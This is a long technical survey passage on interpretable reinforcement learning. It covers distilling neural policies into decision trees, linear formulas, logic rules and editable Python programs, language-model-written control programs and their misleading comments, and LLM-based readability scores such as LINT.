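In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) base that decision on money. They simulated a 370-megawatt offshore wind farm using real Belgian data. The farm announces its production in advance, and the grid operator charges or pays it for deviating, depending on whether the deviation helps to balance the grid. The controller chooses how far to deviate each minute, but the price isn't known until the end of the quarter-hour.

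A network learned this task by reinforcement learning, and the researchers fitted simpler models to its actions. For one of these models, they weighted the errors:

```
loss = average of  w(g) × (network's action − copy's action)²
```

Here g is the network's profit in that quarter-hour compared with what a simple price rule would have earned, and w increases with g. An error of 10 megawatts therefore gets more weight when the network earned much more than the rule. VIPER's weights instead depend on how much a wrong action could lose.

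The weighted model is an **explainable boosting machine**, not a decision tree. It adds up separate contributions from single inputs and pairs of inputs. Each contribution can be drawn as a curve or a heat map. The trees in the study were baselines, fitted to the network's actions without weights.

In the table, R² measures how closely a model fits the network's actions, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Costs are in euros per megawatt of capacity per quarter-hour.

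| Controller | R² | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| No control | – | 3.22 |
| Simple price rule | – | 1.47 |
| Tree, depth 2 | 0.38 | 1.21 |
| Tree, depth 3 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Boosting machine, 15 terms | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Boosting machine, 7 terms | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Boosting machine, 7 terms, weighted | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Neural network | – | 0.21 |

The weighted seven-term model costs 23% less than the better tree, but most of that difference comes from the type of model, since the unweighted version already costs 16% less than the tree. Adding weights reduces the model's cost by a further 8% but leaves R², a standard measure of fidelity, unchanged. Bruninx and colleagues did not fit a weighted tree. Weights might help a small tree more, since it can reproduce less of what the network does.

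Making the model easier to justify raised the average cost from 0.36 to 0.63, a much larger change than the reduction the weights had achieved. In the 15-term model, a farm that had already produced more than announced tended to raise its output further, even if the surplus was only a forecasting error. No expert could defend that behavior to the grid operator, so the researchers replaced the term that caused it and kept only effects they could justify.

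### Linear pieces and logical rules

In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) copy a network into a set of linear formulas. Each formula has a reference point, and the agent uses the formula whose reference point is closest to the current state. This divides the states into Voronoi regions.

The method starts with one formula for all states and fits it to the network's actions. It then uses the critic, the part of the trained agent that estimates Q, to find states where the formula's action has a low value. It puts new reference points among those states, refits all the formulas and repeats the process. In one run on continuous Mountain Car, it ended with three formulas:

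```
left slope:     push = −8.97 × position + 30.0 × velocity − 6.66
valley floor:   push = −1.85 × position + 39.9 × velocity − 1.57
right slope:    push = 1
```

A car at rest at position −0.5 gets a push of about −0.64, which is to the left. A car at rest at −0.88, high on the left slope, gets a full push to the right. A reader can therefore work out with a calculator that the policy first backs the car up the left hill and then drives it toward the flag.

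The next table compares this method with a version that places new reference points at random. Each figure is an average over 20 runs.

| Task | Network's return | Critic-guided: return | Formulas | Random: return | Formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small navigation task | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
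| Two-legged walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

The critic mainly makes the policy smaller, and it clearly improves the return only on the walker. A possible weakness is that a low Q-value doesn't always mean a bad action. If the lander is already falling too fast, every action has a low value, and another formula won't help. VIPER avoids this problem by comparing actions within the same state.

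Even the smaller policies can be long. LunarLander has eight inputs and two outputs, so each formula and its reference point together contain 26 numbers, and 56 such pairs contain about 1,450. Deproost and colleagues don't report how closely the formulas match the network's actions, so their results show only how well the formulas would replace the network, not how well they describe it.

By contrast, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) report fidelity but not return in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*. Inductive logic programming searches for the shortest set of logical rules that fits a list of examples, using facts the researcher has named in advance. In a simulated warehouse where two robots deliver shelves, it summarised one robot's policy in ten rules. One rule is that the robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf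 is at most one square to the north.

The ten rules are far easier to read than 56 linear formulas, but they don't account for most of the robot's actions. The researchers measured how often the rules allowed the action the robot took. This share rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. The measure is lenient, because it counts a match even when the rules allow several actions.

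The rules did best on "load", which has one clear purpose. Turns were harder to capture, partly because three left turns have the same effect as one right turn. Veronese and colleagues use the rules to study how training progresses and never test them as a robot's controller, so it is not known how many shelves a robot following them would deliver.

### A gear table that engineers can check

Some industries already have a preferred form for readable policies. Car makers often store control rules in lookup tables, which engineers can test entry by entry. Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025) write in *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering* that regulations rule out neural networks in this kind of software. They therefore turned a network that chooses gears for an automatic transmission into a table.

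The network has three inputs: vehicle speed, engine speed and the position of the accelerator pedal. Laflamme and colleagues queried it at 100 values of each input, a million combinations in all, and fitted a tree of depth 3 to the answers. They then collected all the thresholds in the tree. There were two for vehicle speed, four for engine speed and one for the pedal, which divide the inputs into 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 cells. Each cell contains the gear that the tree chooses there. This is the half of the table for a pedal pressed no more than halfway, with identical rows merged:

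| Engine speed (rpm) | Up to 20 km/h | 20 to 40 km/h | Above 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,091 | gear 2 | gear 6 | gear 8 |
| 2,091 to 3,667 | gear 3 | gear 3 | gear 8 |
| Above 3,667 | gear 3 | gear 3 | gear 5 |

In a simulated standard driving test, the network achieved 46.50 miles per gallon, the tree 40.88 and the existing controller 38.76. The tree also followed the required speed more closely, with no violations, while the network and the existing controller had eight each. However, Laflamme and colleagues had copied 34 networks and picked this tree because it beat the existing controller. Results for trees of depth 3 varied widely. Trees needed a depth of about 9 to match their networks reliably, which would make the table much larger. On driving tests that the networks had not trained on, the small trees generally used more fuel than the networks.

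The bottom right entry looks wrong. Above 40 km/h with the pedal pressed lightly, the car stays in gear 8 until the engine speed passes 3,667 rpm, then drops to gear 5, which makes the engine turn even faster. In the driving test, the tree made this downshift shortly before the 300-second mark, while the network and the existing controller both stayed in gear 8. So the mistake came from the small tree, not the network. Laflamme and colleagues suggest that an engineer could change the entry to 8 and run the test again.

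## Reading and editing a game-playing program

In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) edited programs that play Atari video games by hand and tested the results. Their method, INTERPRETER, copies a neural policy into an oblique decision tree and prints the tree as Python code. The conditions in the code refer to named objects such as the ball, whereas the Moore machines for Atari used symbols that only a network could compute.

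### From network to Python

INTERPRETER starts with a list of features, such as the current and previous coordinates of each object on the screen. It works as follows:

1. Drop every feature that never changes, such as the horizontal position of a paddle that only moves up and down.
2. Add the difference between each pair of remaining features.
3. Run ten rounds of DAgger with 10,000 steps of play in each, using VIPER's weights if the teacher provides Q-values. In every round, fit a tree with CART, up to a set number of leaves.
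4. Keep the tree that performs best, turn its tests into if-else statements, and merge branches that lead to the same action.

Step 2 makes the tree oblique only in a narrow sense, because each test can combine at most two features, with weights of 1 and −1. Such a test can measure how far the paddle is above the ball. On the Atari games, no axis-aligned tree came close to the teacher's return, even with many nodes. Step 1 keeps the number of differences manageable by dropping constant features. In Seaquest, a submarine game, this reduces the features from 172 to 54 and the pairs from 14,706 to 1,431.

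In Pong, programs of equal size scored about the same with and without VIPER's weights, unlike the trees in VIPER's own Pong experiment.

With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games, and 16 nodes were enough on Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. On simulated robots, they matched the teacher for the cheetah and the swimmer but couldn't control a two-legged walker or a one-legged hopper. No single program matched the teacher on Tennis, but joining two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, improved the result. In the larger 2025 comparison, Kohler and colleagues found that copied policies for object-based Atari games fell short of their teachers on average, though trees tended to do better than the other forms.

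### A Pong player in seven comparisons

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth until one side has 21 points. The agent controls the right-hand paddle, and its score is its own points minus the opponent's. One of the programs that Kohler and colleagues print scored 15.5. In plain words, it reads:

```
if the paddle is well above the ball:
    if the ball is deep in the opponent's half:      move up
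    else if the paddle is very far above the ball:   move down
    else:                                            stay
else if the ball is in the opponent's half:
    if the opponent is high up or near the middle:   move down
    else:                                            move up
else if the ball is above a certain diagonal line
     and the paddle is at most slightly above it:    move up
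else:                                                stay
```

Each phrase stands for an exact comparison. For example, "well above the ball" means that the paddle's height coordinate minus the ball's is at most −0.59 on a rescaled axis that runs downwards. There are seven comparisons, far fewer than in VIPER's Pong tree. However, that tree played a different implementation of Pong, so the scores aren't comparable.

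Six of the seven comparisons involve the ball. The other checks the height of the opponent's paddle, which is an odd basis for the agent's movements. Read literally, this test moves the agent's paddle down when the opponent's is high. A reader can find this line in a minute but can't tell from the program why it is there, and Kohler and colleagues don't explain it.

Their printed Seaquest program is harder to follow. Several of its tests subtract a horizontal coordinate from a vertical one, for example a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's height. The subtraction is easy to do, but the result isn't a distance and has no obvious meaning, so these tests are not decomposable in Lipton's sense.

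### The shortcut and how researchers repaired it

The line about the opponent reflects a shortcut that Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found by reading a different tree in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). In their agents, called SCoBots, an extractor lists the objects on the screen, and functions chosen by people calculate relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small network learns to play from these relations, and VIPER then copies it into a tree. When the researchers followed the tree's path for one moment in Pong, they found that the decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball.

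This works because the game makes the opponent follow the ball's height with a short delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%. The opponent's position in the ordinary game is therefore nearly as informative as the ball's. They suggest that agents may prefer the opponent because the ball flickers on the screen. It is uncertain whether this explains the behavior of their own agents, which got object positions from a tool described in *OCAtari* (2023) that can keep track of blinking objects.

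To confirm that the agents relied on the shortcut, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play, which is about −20.7 in the ordinary game. The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained the agent again. The retrained agent scored 17.5 on the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against the invisible opponent.

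Kohler and colleagues repaired their program without retraining it. They replaced the opponent's height with the ball's height in the only test that used it. The edited program did about as well as before on the ordinary game, and it kept its performance in a version where the opponent stops moving after returning the ball. The edit was unusually easy because the two heights are almost always nearly equal, so the old threshold still worked. A feature without such a close substitute would probably need a new threshold, and perhaps new tests.

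They also edited the Seaquest program. According to the manual, the player should rescue divers, but the game gives no reward for picking them up, and neither the network nor the program brought them to the surface. The researchers added a rule at the top of the program that sends the submarine up when a diver's horizontal coordinate is above zero. The agent then rescued at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%. Because the new rule comes first, it overrides every later test, including those for sharks.

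The researchers made all these edits themselves, and they already knew about the Pong shortcut from the earlier work. In their user study, 19 machine learning practitioners rated four kinds of Pong policy, and the Python program got the highest ratings. The participants rated how easily they could correct each policy, but they didn't have to correct one. The instructions also told them that they didn't have to read the policies carefully. The small editing test with LEAPS programs is better evidence because its participants changed the programs.

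### Did the networks take the shortcut too?

A shortcut in a copied program doesn't prove that the network used the same shortcut. As with COMPAS, a copy can match the original closely by using a correlated input instead, and CART may choose between two such inputs because of a tiny difference in the training data. VIPER copied the SCoBots trees from a small network that received object features, so they are not direct evidence about networks that play from the screen image.

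In another experiment by Kohler and colleagues, INTERPRETER's program reproduced a human expert's decisions about fertilising maize but used a different rule. The expert's rule was already known: apply 27, 35 and 54 units at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The program chose the same amount as the expert every time, but it never tests the number of days by itself. It subtracts the days, the grain weight or the biomass from a nitrogen value and compares the results with thresholds such as −930.64. Although Kohler and colleagues present the program as an explanation of the expert's policy, and an agronomist found the features it uses sensible, a reader would not learn from it that the expert fertilises on fixed days.

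Finding out what a network relies on requires separating the two inputs and letting the network itself play. Delfosse and colleagues did this with networks that play from the screen image, and their performance also fell to the level of random play when the opponent was invisible. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues tested six networks with an expanded version of *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of modified Atari games. In their version of Pong, a small program overwrites the game's memory so that the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. The networks had trained only on the ordinary game.

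| Network's training method | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stays still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six went from winning to losing badly. IMPALA, which has a more complex network, lost only three points, so training on the ordinary game doesn't always produce a strong dependence on the opponent.

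A lower score could also mean that the modified game is harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore chose changes that should make games easier, and recruited people to play 15 of the modified games. The players' scores rose on 13 of them, including Pong.

Still, the networks may have failed because the images were unfamiliar. Training images almost never showed the opponent far from the ball's height, and a network may behave erratically on such an image even if it normally follows the ball. A more precise test would move only the opponent's paddle in the image and record how often the network's action changes. Small movements would be best, since the opponent's delay produces similar gaps in height between its paddle and the ball in ordinary play.

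Heat maps were little help to Delfosse and colleagues because they show which parts of the image matter but not how the network uses them. In Pong, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like a sensible basis for playing the game.

Other researchers had noticed similar problems without a readable policy, though Delfosse and colleagues call the shortcut previously unknown. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) used heat maps of a strong Pong network to argue that it had overfit to its particular opponent. In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), Neuwirth and Riley trained networks on their own version of Pong against an opponent that always followed the ball. Against a human, or an opponent that followed the ball only when it was approaching, the trained network did no better than random. Neuwirth and Riley suspected that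 the network was using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. When they made the ball three times as wide, training produced a network that could compete with people, which fits the idea that agents use the opponent because the ball is hard to see.

Researchers could have discovered the problem without a readable tree, but the tree showed them exactly which input to remove, and they could then test the networks for the same weakness.

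### Where the object positions come from

The Pong program takes as input the ball's coordinates, which OCAtari reads directly from the game's memory. An agent that had only the screen image would need a detector to find the ball, usually another neural network, and reading the program would not show how that detector works. If the detector mistook part of the scoreboard for the ball, a reader could still correctly trace how the program computed the action from the coordinates, but the coordinates would be wrong.

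Reading object coordinates from memory can also make object-based policies look more robust than they would be with a camera. When Blüml and colleagues changed the agent's boxer to red in the game Boxing, the score of a network that played from the image fell from 99 to −1. Colour changes had very little effect on the object-based agents. But a colour change doesn't alter the coordinates in memory, so the experiment didn't test whether a detector would still have found the boxer.

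The choice of objects also matters. Kohler and colleagues point out that a Seaquest program can't respond to low oxygen if the oxygen bar isn't among its inputs. In Ms. Pac-Man, an extractor may treat the walls as background, although the agent needs them to find its way. A reader would see that the program has no test for oxygen or walls, but couldn't tell from the code whether that information was useless or missing from the inputs.

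Engineers can test the extractor separately by comparing its output with known object positions. *OCAtari* reports an F1 score of 94% for its memory reader. This score combines the share of reported objects that are correct with the share of real objects that the extractor finds. Two learned detectors scored lower, partly because many Atari objects span only a few pixels.

Delfosse and colleagues also tested how accurately an agent must detect objects. They hid 5% of objects at random and shifted the rest by a few pixels, and the agents still learned to play about as well on eight of nine games. But these agents used networks to choose their actions, so the result may not hold for trees, where a small shift can push a value across a threshold. An average detection score, like average fidelity, can also hide errors in the states that matter most.

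The other reply is that many tasks don't need an object detector. The automatic transmission, for example, gets its three inputs from sensors that engineers can check one by one, so the readable part of the controller covers nearly everything between the measurement and the action. A robot that has to find objects with a camera doesn't have this advantage.

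## Control programs written by language models

INTERPRETER's Pong program checks the opponent's paddle because the copying algorithm found a useful correlation with it. A person writing a Pong player would start with the ball. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, have learned from a huge amount of human-written code, and researchers now use them to write policies. Researchers need the model only during the search, and the agent runs the finished program without it.

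### Propose, run, keep, rewrite

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, use a typical version of the method:

1. Describe the observations, actions and goal to the model, and ask it for ten programs.
2. Run each program for ten episodes and average its return. A program that crashes gets the lowest score.
3. Put the best programs into a new prompt, together with their scores.
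4. Ask the model to change one of them or combine several.
5. Replace the weakest programs with the new ones and repeat.

Hein and colleagues evolved their formulas in much the same way, but with random recombination in place of step 4. Programs edited by a language model tend to run without crashing. In *Code to Control*, by Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), a model revised Atari programs after every episode, and no program crashed in 360 episodes. But 72% of the episodes scored below the best earlier episode in the same run, so the search has to keep its best program. It can also be hard to tell why an edit failed, because either the model's diagnosis of the problem or its code could be wrong. *REFLEX* (2026) separates diagnosis from coding so that people can check each one.

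Earlier searches used small languages, such as those for the racing car and the Karel grid. Language models usually write Python, which can express any calculation and any kind of memory. The search remains feasible because the model mostly proposes programs that a person might write, with familiar techniques and meaningful names. For example, it can propose a PID controller without a researcher putting one in a sketch. However, this focus on familiar programs also narrows the search. Python also doesn't limit a program's length.

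### Landing a spacecraft

Guo and colleagues compared three ways of prompting GPT-4o to write programs for LunarLander. FunSearch, the method that produced the sparse-maze program, shows the model programs ordered from worst to best. Evolution of Heuristics alternates between five kinds of instruction. EvoEngineer adds episode statistics, descriptions of failures and hints about the task to the prompt. The network in the table learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

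| Policy | Average return | Episodes scoring 200 or more | Model calls | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 214 | 60% | – | – |
| FunSearch | 9 | 22% | 45 | 20–35 |
| Evolution of Heuristics | 6 | 16% | 45 | 25–40 |
| EvoEngineer | 67 | 40% | 45 | 30–50 |
| EvoEngineer, longer search | 144 | 70% | 200 | 59 |

The longer search and the network's training each took about a million simulation steps. Guo and colleagues emphasise the program's higher success rate, but its average return is a third lower than the network's because its failures score very badly. They report no spread for the longer search. If its success rate comes from ten episodes, as the scores in the search do, the program's lead over the network is one episode.

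Their evidence for interpretability is the line count and their own reading of a simplified excerpt. The excerpt has separate rules for high, middle and low altitudes. In plain words, the first part is:

```
if height > 0.6:
    if vertical speed < -1.0:              fire the main engine
    if angle > 0.05 or rotation > 0.1:     fire the right engine
    if angle < -0.05 or rotation < -0.1:   fire the left engine
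```

The agent takes the first action whose test is true. Suppose the lander is tilted at 0.06 but already rotating back at −0.2. The program still fires the right engine, which speeds up the rotation when it should be slowing down. A reader can find this probable flaw quickly, though the full program has further tests for rotation that may correct it.

Stronger models have since removed the performance gap on many tasks. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the source code of 16 simulated tasks and let it write, test and revise programs by itself. The programs beat networks trained with standard methods on 15 of the tasks. On LunarLander with continuous engine control, they averaged 290, compared with 228 for PPO. Reaching a target score took about 20,000 simulation steps, compared with 2.1 million for PPO. Programs written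 without the source code did about as well on this task, averaging 291. On two walking tasks, the programs beat PPO but lost to DreamerV3, which trains its policy inside a learned simulation.

These programs can still depend on details of their inputs. On the DoorKey puzzle, one set of programs succeeded every time when the agent saw a 7 × 7 area, but never when it saw a 5 × 5 area. After the language model rewrote them once, without further play, they again succeeded every time.

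### Rolling steel and wrestling

*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) studies an industrial task in which a rolling mill thins a hot steel slab in several passes. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the simulator's source code and notes on metallurgy. In each round, it proposed three strategies in words, picked one and turned it into code. It then received the results for each part of the reward in eight scenarios.

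The best program scored 55.5, compared with 41.0 for three simple rules that the researchers wrote by hand. The researchers didn't compare the program with a network. Only one of 52 searches found a program this good, and the median best score across searches was 30.4, lower than that of the handwritten rules. The best program also exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times in 81 test cases, compared with four times for the handwritten rules. Searches of 30 rounds took a median of 40 minutes, and the model typically read 5.7 million tokens (word fragments) per search.

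The model tended to return to standard metallurgical strategies. This makes the programs easier for an engineer to recognise, but Siboni and colleagues count it as a failure because the search rarely found anything unconventional. Their evidence that the programs are interpretable is their own reading of the best program and an automatic audit of 174 programs.

*PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a game in which two balls try to push each other out of a ring. Each new program plays against a pool of earlier ones and joins the pool if it wins more than 60% of the time. The researchers used three language models, Hunyuan, Qwen and DeepSeek. After 20 rounds, the resulting program won every match against a random player and against programs produced by three simpler prompting methods. The researchers call such programs interpretable, but they didn't test whether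 people can understand them or compare them with a trained network.

### A transformer that writes in a small language

Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, kept the small Karel language and trained their own transformer to write in it. They treated writing a program as a decision problem in which the state is the unfinished program, each action applies one grammar rule, and the reward is the finished program's return. The transformer learned from the 50,000 programs that Trivedi and colleagues had generated for LEAPS.

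On six Karel tasks, the transformer's programs scored higher than those from LEAPS on four, the same on one and lower on one. The transformer tried between 28 and 63 programs per task, while LEAPS tried between 295 and 30,278. On the staircase task, for example, the transformer scored 1.1 after 49 programs, and LEAPS averaged 0.74 after 298.

Krishnan and colleagues used inductive logic programming, the method Veronese and colleagues used for warehouse robots, to learn rules from 1,297 chess moves by beginners. The rules suggest a move when certain features are present, such as one piece attacking two others. By one measure, they imitated beginners better than random moves did. Krishnan and colleagues left it to future work to test whether players can understand the rules or improve by using them.

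### Putting a program into words

A language model can also describe a program that another method has found. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) try this in *Scheduling That Speaks* with ProRL, a framework that schedules jobs on factory machines. Factories often schedule jobs with simple dispatching rules, such as "take the job with the most work remaining". ProRL searches for a program that switches between five such rules as conditions change. It needs no teacher network and limits programs to a depth of 4.

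On problems with 100 jobs and 20 machines, ProRL's schedules took 1.0% longer than the best known ones, compared with 7.1% for a network choosing among the same rules and 7.7% for the best single rule. However, ProRL trained separately on each problem, so these results don't show how well one program would handle a new problem.

One published program begins as follows:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
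    take the job with the most work remaining
else if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
    take the job with the fewest operations remaining
else:
    take the job with the shortest next operation
```

AM is the share of machines that are available, and AO is the share of operations that are available. The other three inputs measure unevenness: LD in the machines' loads, JD in the jobs' remaining times, and ST in the lengths of the remaining operations. Each of these three is the largest value minus the smallest, divided by the largest, so 0 means that all the values are equal.

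Suppose LD, AM and JD are 0.5, AO is 0.6 and ST is 0.9. The first sum is

```
1.00 + 0.395 - 0.42 + 0.72 - 0.42 - 1.656 = -0.381
```

so the program goes on to the second condition. That sum is about 0.73, and the program takes the job with the fewest operations remaining. If ST were 0.5 instead, the first sum would be 0.355, and the program would take the job with the most work remaining.

Hu and colleagues gave the program and the definitions to ChatGPT-4.1 and asked for an explanation. Its notes on single terms are accurate, for example that AO strongly favours the first rule and ST strongly opposes it. But according to its summary, users should expect the first rule when many operations are available "and resources are balanced". If "resources" means the machines, this is backwards, because LD's positive weight makes the first rule more likely when the load is uneven. The input's name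 may have caused the mistake, since Hu and colleagues call LD "machine load balance" even though it rises as the load becomes less balanced.

They propose a check that could catch such errors, but don't report running it. The check requires an explanation to mention only inputs that appear in the program and to give each input's influence the same sign as its weight. To apply it to the summary above, someone would first have to decide whether "resources" refers to LD. The check would also pass an explanation that leaves out important terms, and it ignores how much each input varies in practice. An input with a large weight has little influence on the choice if its value hardly ever changes.

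### Comments that do not match the code

When a language model writes the program, it often writes comments as well. The computer ignores comments, so a false one doesn't affect the return, and a search based on return has no reason to remove it. Siboni and colleagues found an example in their best program. This is the part that chooses how much thickness to remove:

```
if 0 < remaining <= largest allowed:
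    remove all that remains                  # finishing pass
if remaining < largest allowed:
    remove half of what remains              # CONSERVATIVE: split into two passes
else:
    remove thickness * (1 - exp(-strain))    # AGGRESSIVE: strain-based reduction
```

The "conservative" line never runs on a slab that still needs thinning, because whenever its condition is true, the first test has already ended the decision. A reader who trusted the comment would wrongly expect a cautious final stage.

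The first comment is misleading in a less obvious way. In one test, the slab was 5.400015 mm thick and the target was 2 mm, leaving 3.400015 mm to remove. The largest allowed reduction was 3.4 mm, so the condition for the finishing pass failed by 0.000015 mm. The last line then applied with a strain of 0.1 and returned a reduction of about 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores passes below 1 mm, so nothing changed and the program returned the same reduction until the episode ended. It stalled like this in five of 42 unfamiliar scenarios.

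The audit had missed the problem because it did not require the programs to keep making progress. It proved only that none of the 174 programs ever makes the slab too thin. An early version also produced false proofs for 63 programs, including the best one, that a thicker slab always gets at least as large a reduction. The best program removes 2.0 mm at a thickness of 7.00 mm but only 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm.

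A comment can also be true and still give the wrong impression. In one of Zhang and colleagues' programs for the combat game StarCraft, a unit chooses its target by the lowest score:

```
score = 0.2 * health + 0.1 * shield + 2 * distance
```

Distance has by far the largest weight in the ranking and is measured in multiples of about nine map squares, so a unit will leave an almost defeated enemy for an undamaged one that is only about 1.4 map units closer. The comment, "Rank by health fraction, shield fraction, and distance", suggests instead that units finish off weakened enemies first.

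The explanations that guide a search can be just as unreliable. In an example from Lv and colleagues, the language model's feedback was that a wrestling program should move slowly when its energy was low, rather than stop completely. In the model's description of the revised program, however, it still stops when its energy is low. Either the revision did not follow the advice or the description is wrong, and the example does not include the code needed to tell which.

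Running a program is a better test of what it does than reading its comments. To test whether a maze program brakes to stay near its goal, Zhang and colleagues ran it on recorded states in which the agent was inside the goal area but moving away from the centre. The program pushed against the motion in 99.87% of these states, compared with 28.64% for the recorded actions. In a similar test in Siboni and colleagues' audit, 53% of the programs never changed the rolling speed in response to force or temperature on any of about 200 test inputs.

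### Numbers without reasons

Some constants in these programs have a clear origin. One of Ahmed and colleagues' Pong programs moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late. After seeing a record of the game, the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed the target:

```
target height = ball height + 5 * (ball's vertical movement per step)
```

It also had the paddle stop within 4 pixels of the target instead of 8. The score rose from −8 to 18. The new target depends only on the ball, and it is easy to see why looking ahead helps. It is less clear why the program should look exactly five steps ahead. The lookahead and the stopping distance changed at the same time, so we can't tell from the result how much each contributed.

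Other constants have no explanation in the code. When a unit retreats during the first 25 steps of the battle, the StarCraft program adds −0.35 to the unit's vertical direction. These numbers may reflect the layout of the map, or they may just have worked in testing.

The search itself may produce many such numbers. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) took single programs from the middle of searches on mathematical benchmarks and tuned only their constants with a standard optimiser. The tuned program often matched or beat the search's final result, which suggests that much of the later rewriting had only adjusted numbers. Control programs may behave differently, but it would be risky to assume that a late change to a threshold reflects a new insight.

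Tuned constants are easier to accept if people know which parts of the program they belong to. Ahmed and colleagues tested programs for the game Flappy Bird under changed physics. In three of five cases where a program failed, adjusting only its constants let it survive the full test again. When they reversed gravity, no choice of constants worked. A reader could therefore treat the program's structure as its strategy and the constants as settings for a particular environment.

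### Too long, or no longer rules

Researchers have rarely measured how much programs grow during a search. Guo and colleagues write that their longer search shortened the code from 80 lines to 59, but their results list 30 to 50 lines for the shorter searches. Lv and colleagues' winning program was the longest of the five they compared. Siboni and colleagues also observe that better programs tend to be longer. A search that rewards only return does not favour short programs, although researchers could subtract a penalty for each line, much as Topin and colleagues penalised each test in a tree.

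Programs can be hard to read for reasons other than length. For simulated robots, Ahmed and colleagues have a language model write a list of meaningful quantities, such as the body's tilt or the difference between two legs. A random search then fits a table of weights that converts these quantities into a force for each joint. Each quantity is clear, but every force depends on all of them, as in a single layer of a neural network.

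One of Zhang and colleagues' programs controls a simulated cheetah by comparing the current state with examples drawn from 10,000 recorded steps and blending their actions according to similarity, a method called kernel ridge regression. The code can be short and clear, but the reasons for the cheetah's movements are in the recorded data, which is too long for anyone to read through.

To avoid the stalls in steel rolling, Siboni and colleagues suggest keeping a small set of programs, simulating all of them on each new job and using the one that scores best. A set of four from the same search as the best program finished 41 of the 42 unfamiliar scenarios, compared with 37 for the best program alone. An engineer can still read the program that runs, but its code doesn't show why it was chosen over the other three, because that depends on the simulation results.

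## Scoring readability without human readers

Researchers who call their policies readable have usually judged this by eye. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* says only that the programs from three earlier methods are "intuitively" more interpretable than its own networks. Testing with people is slow and expensive, partly because participants must understand both programming and the task. Several groups have therefore tried to calculate a readability score, either by giving the policy to a language model or by measuring the policy itself.

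### Explaining a program and rebuilding it

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, test whether a program's behaviour survives a translation into plain words and back. Their score, LINT (short for LLM-based interpretability), uses three copies of the language model GPT-4:

1. The explainer receives the program and a description of its programming language, and explains in plain words what the program does. It may mention numbers, but it must not go through the code line by line or use programming jargon.
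2. The verifier checks the explanation for jargon. If it finds any, the explainer writes a new explanation.
3. The reconstructor receives the explanation and the description of the language, but not the program. It writes five new programs.
4. The score is the similarity in behaviour between the original and the closest of the five.

For a set of n programs, the score is the average:

```
LINT = (1/n) × sum over all programs p of B(p, rebuild(explain(p)))
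```

B measures how similarly two programs behave, on a scale from 0 to 1. The limits on the explanation are essential because without them, the explainer could describe a neural network by listing all its weights, and the reconstructor could copy it perfectly.

Bashir and colleagues first tried LINT on ten C programs for standard problems, such as listing prime numbers. The clean versions all scored 1.0, while versions taken from the winners of a contest for unreadable code all scored 0. This test is easy because GPT-4 can write such a program from memory once the explanation mentions prime numbers.

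The main test used MicroRTS, a strategy game in which workers collect resources and put up buildings that train fighting units. A search algorithm had written 20 of the programs in a small language, and people had written another ten in Java. To make the programs less readable, the researchers added useless code, such as a check that a unit can build before it harvests, which changes nothing because only units that can build can harvest. The table shows how often the rebuilt program chose the same action as the original, and how often it had the same result against ten opponents.

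| Programs | Measure | Original | Some useless code | More useless code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesised | Same action | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Synthesised | Same match result | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Human-written | Same action | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Human-written | Same match result | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

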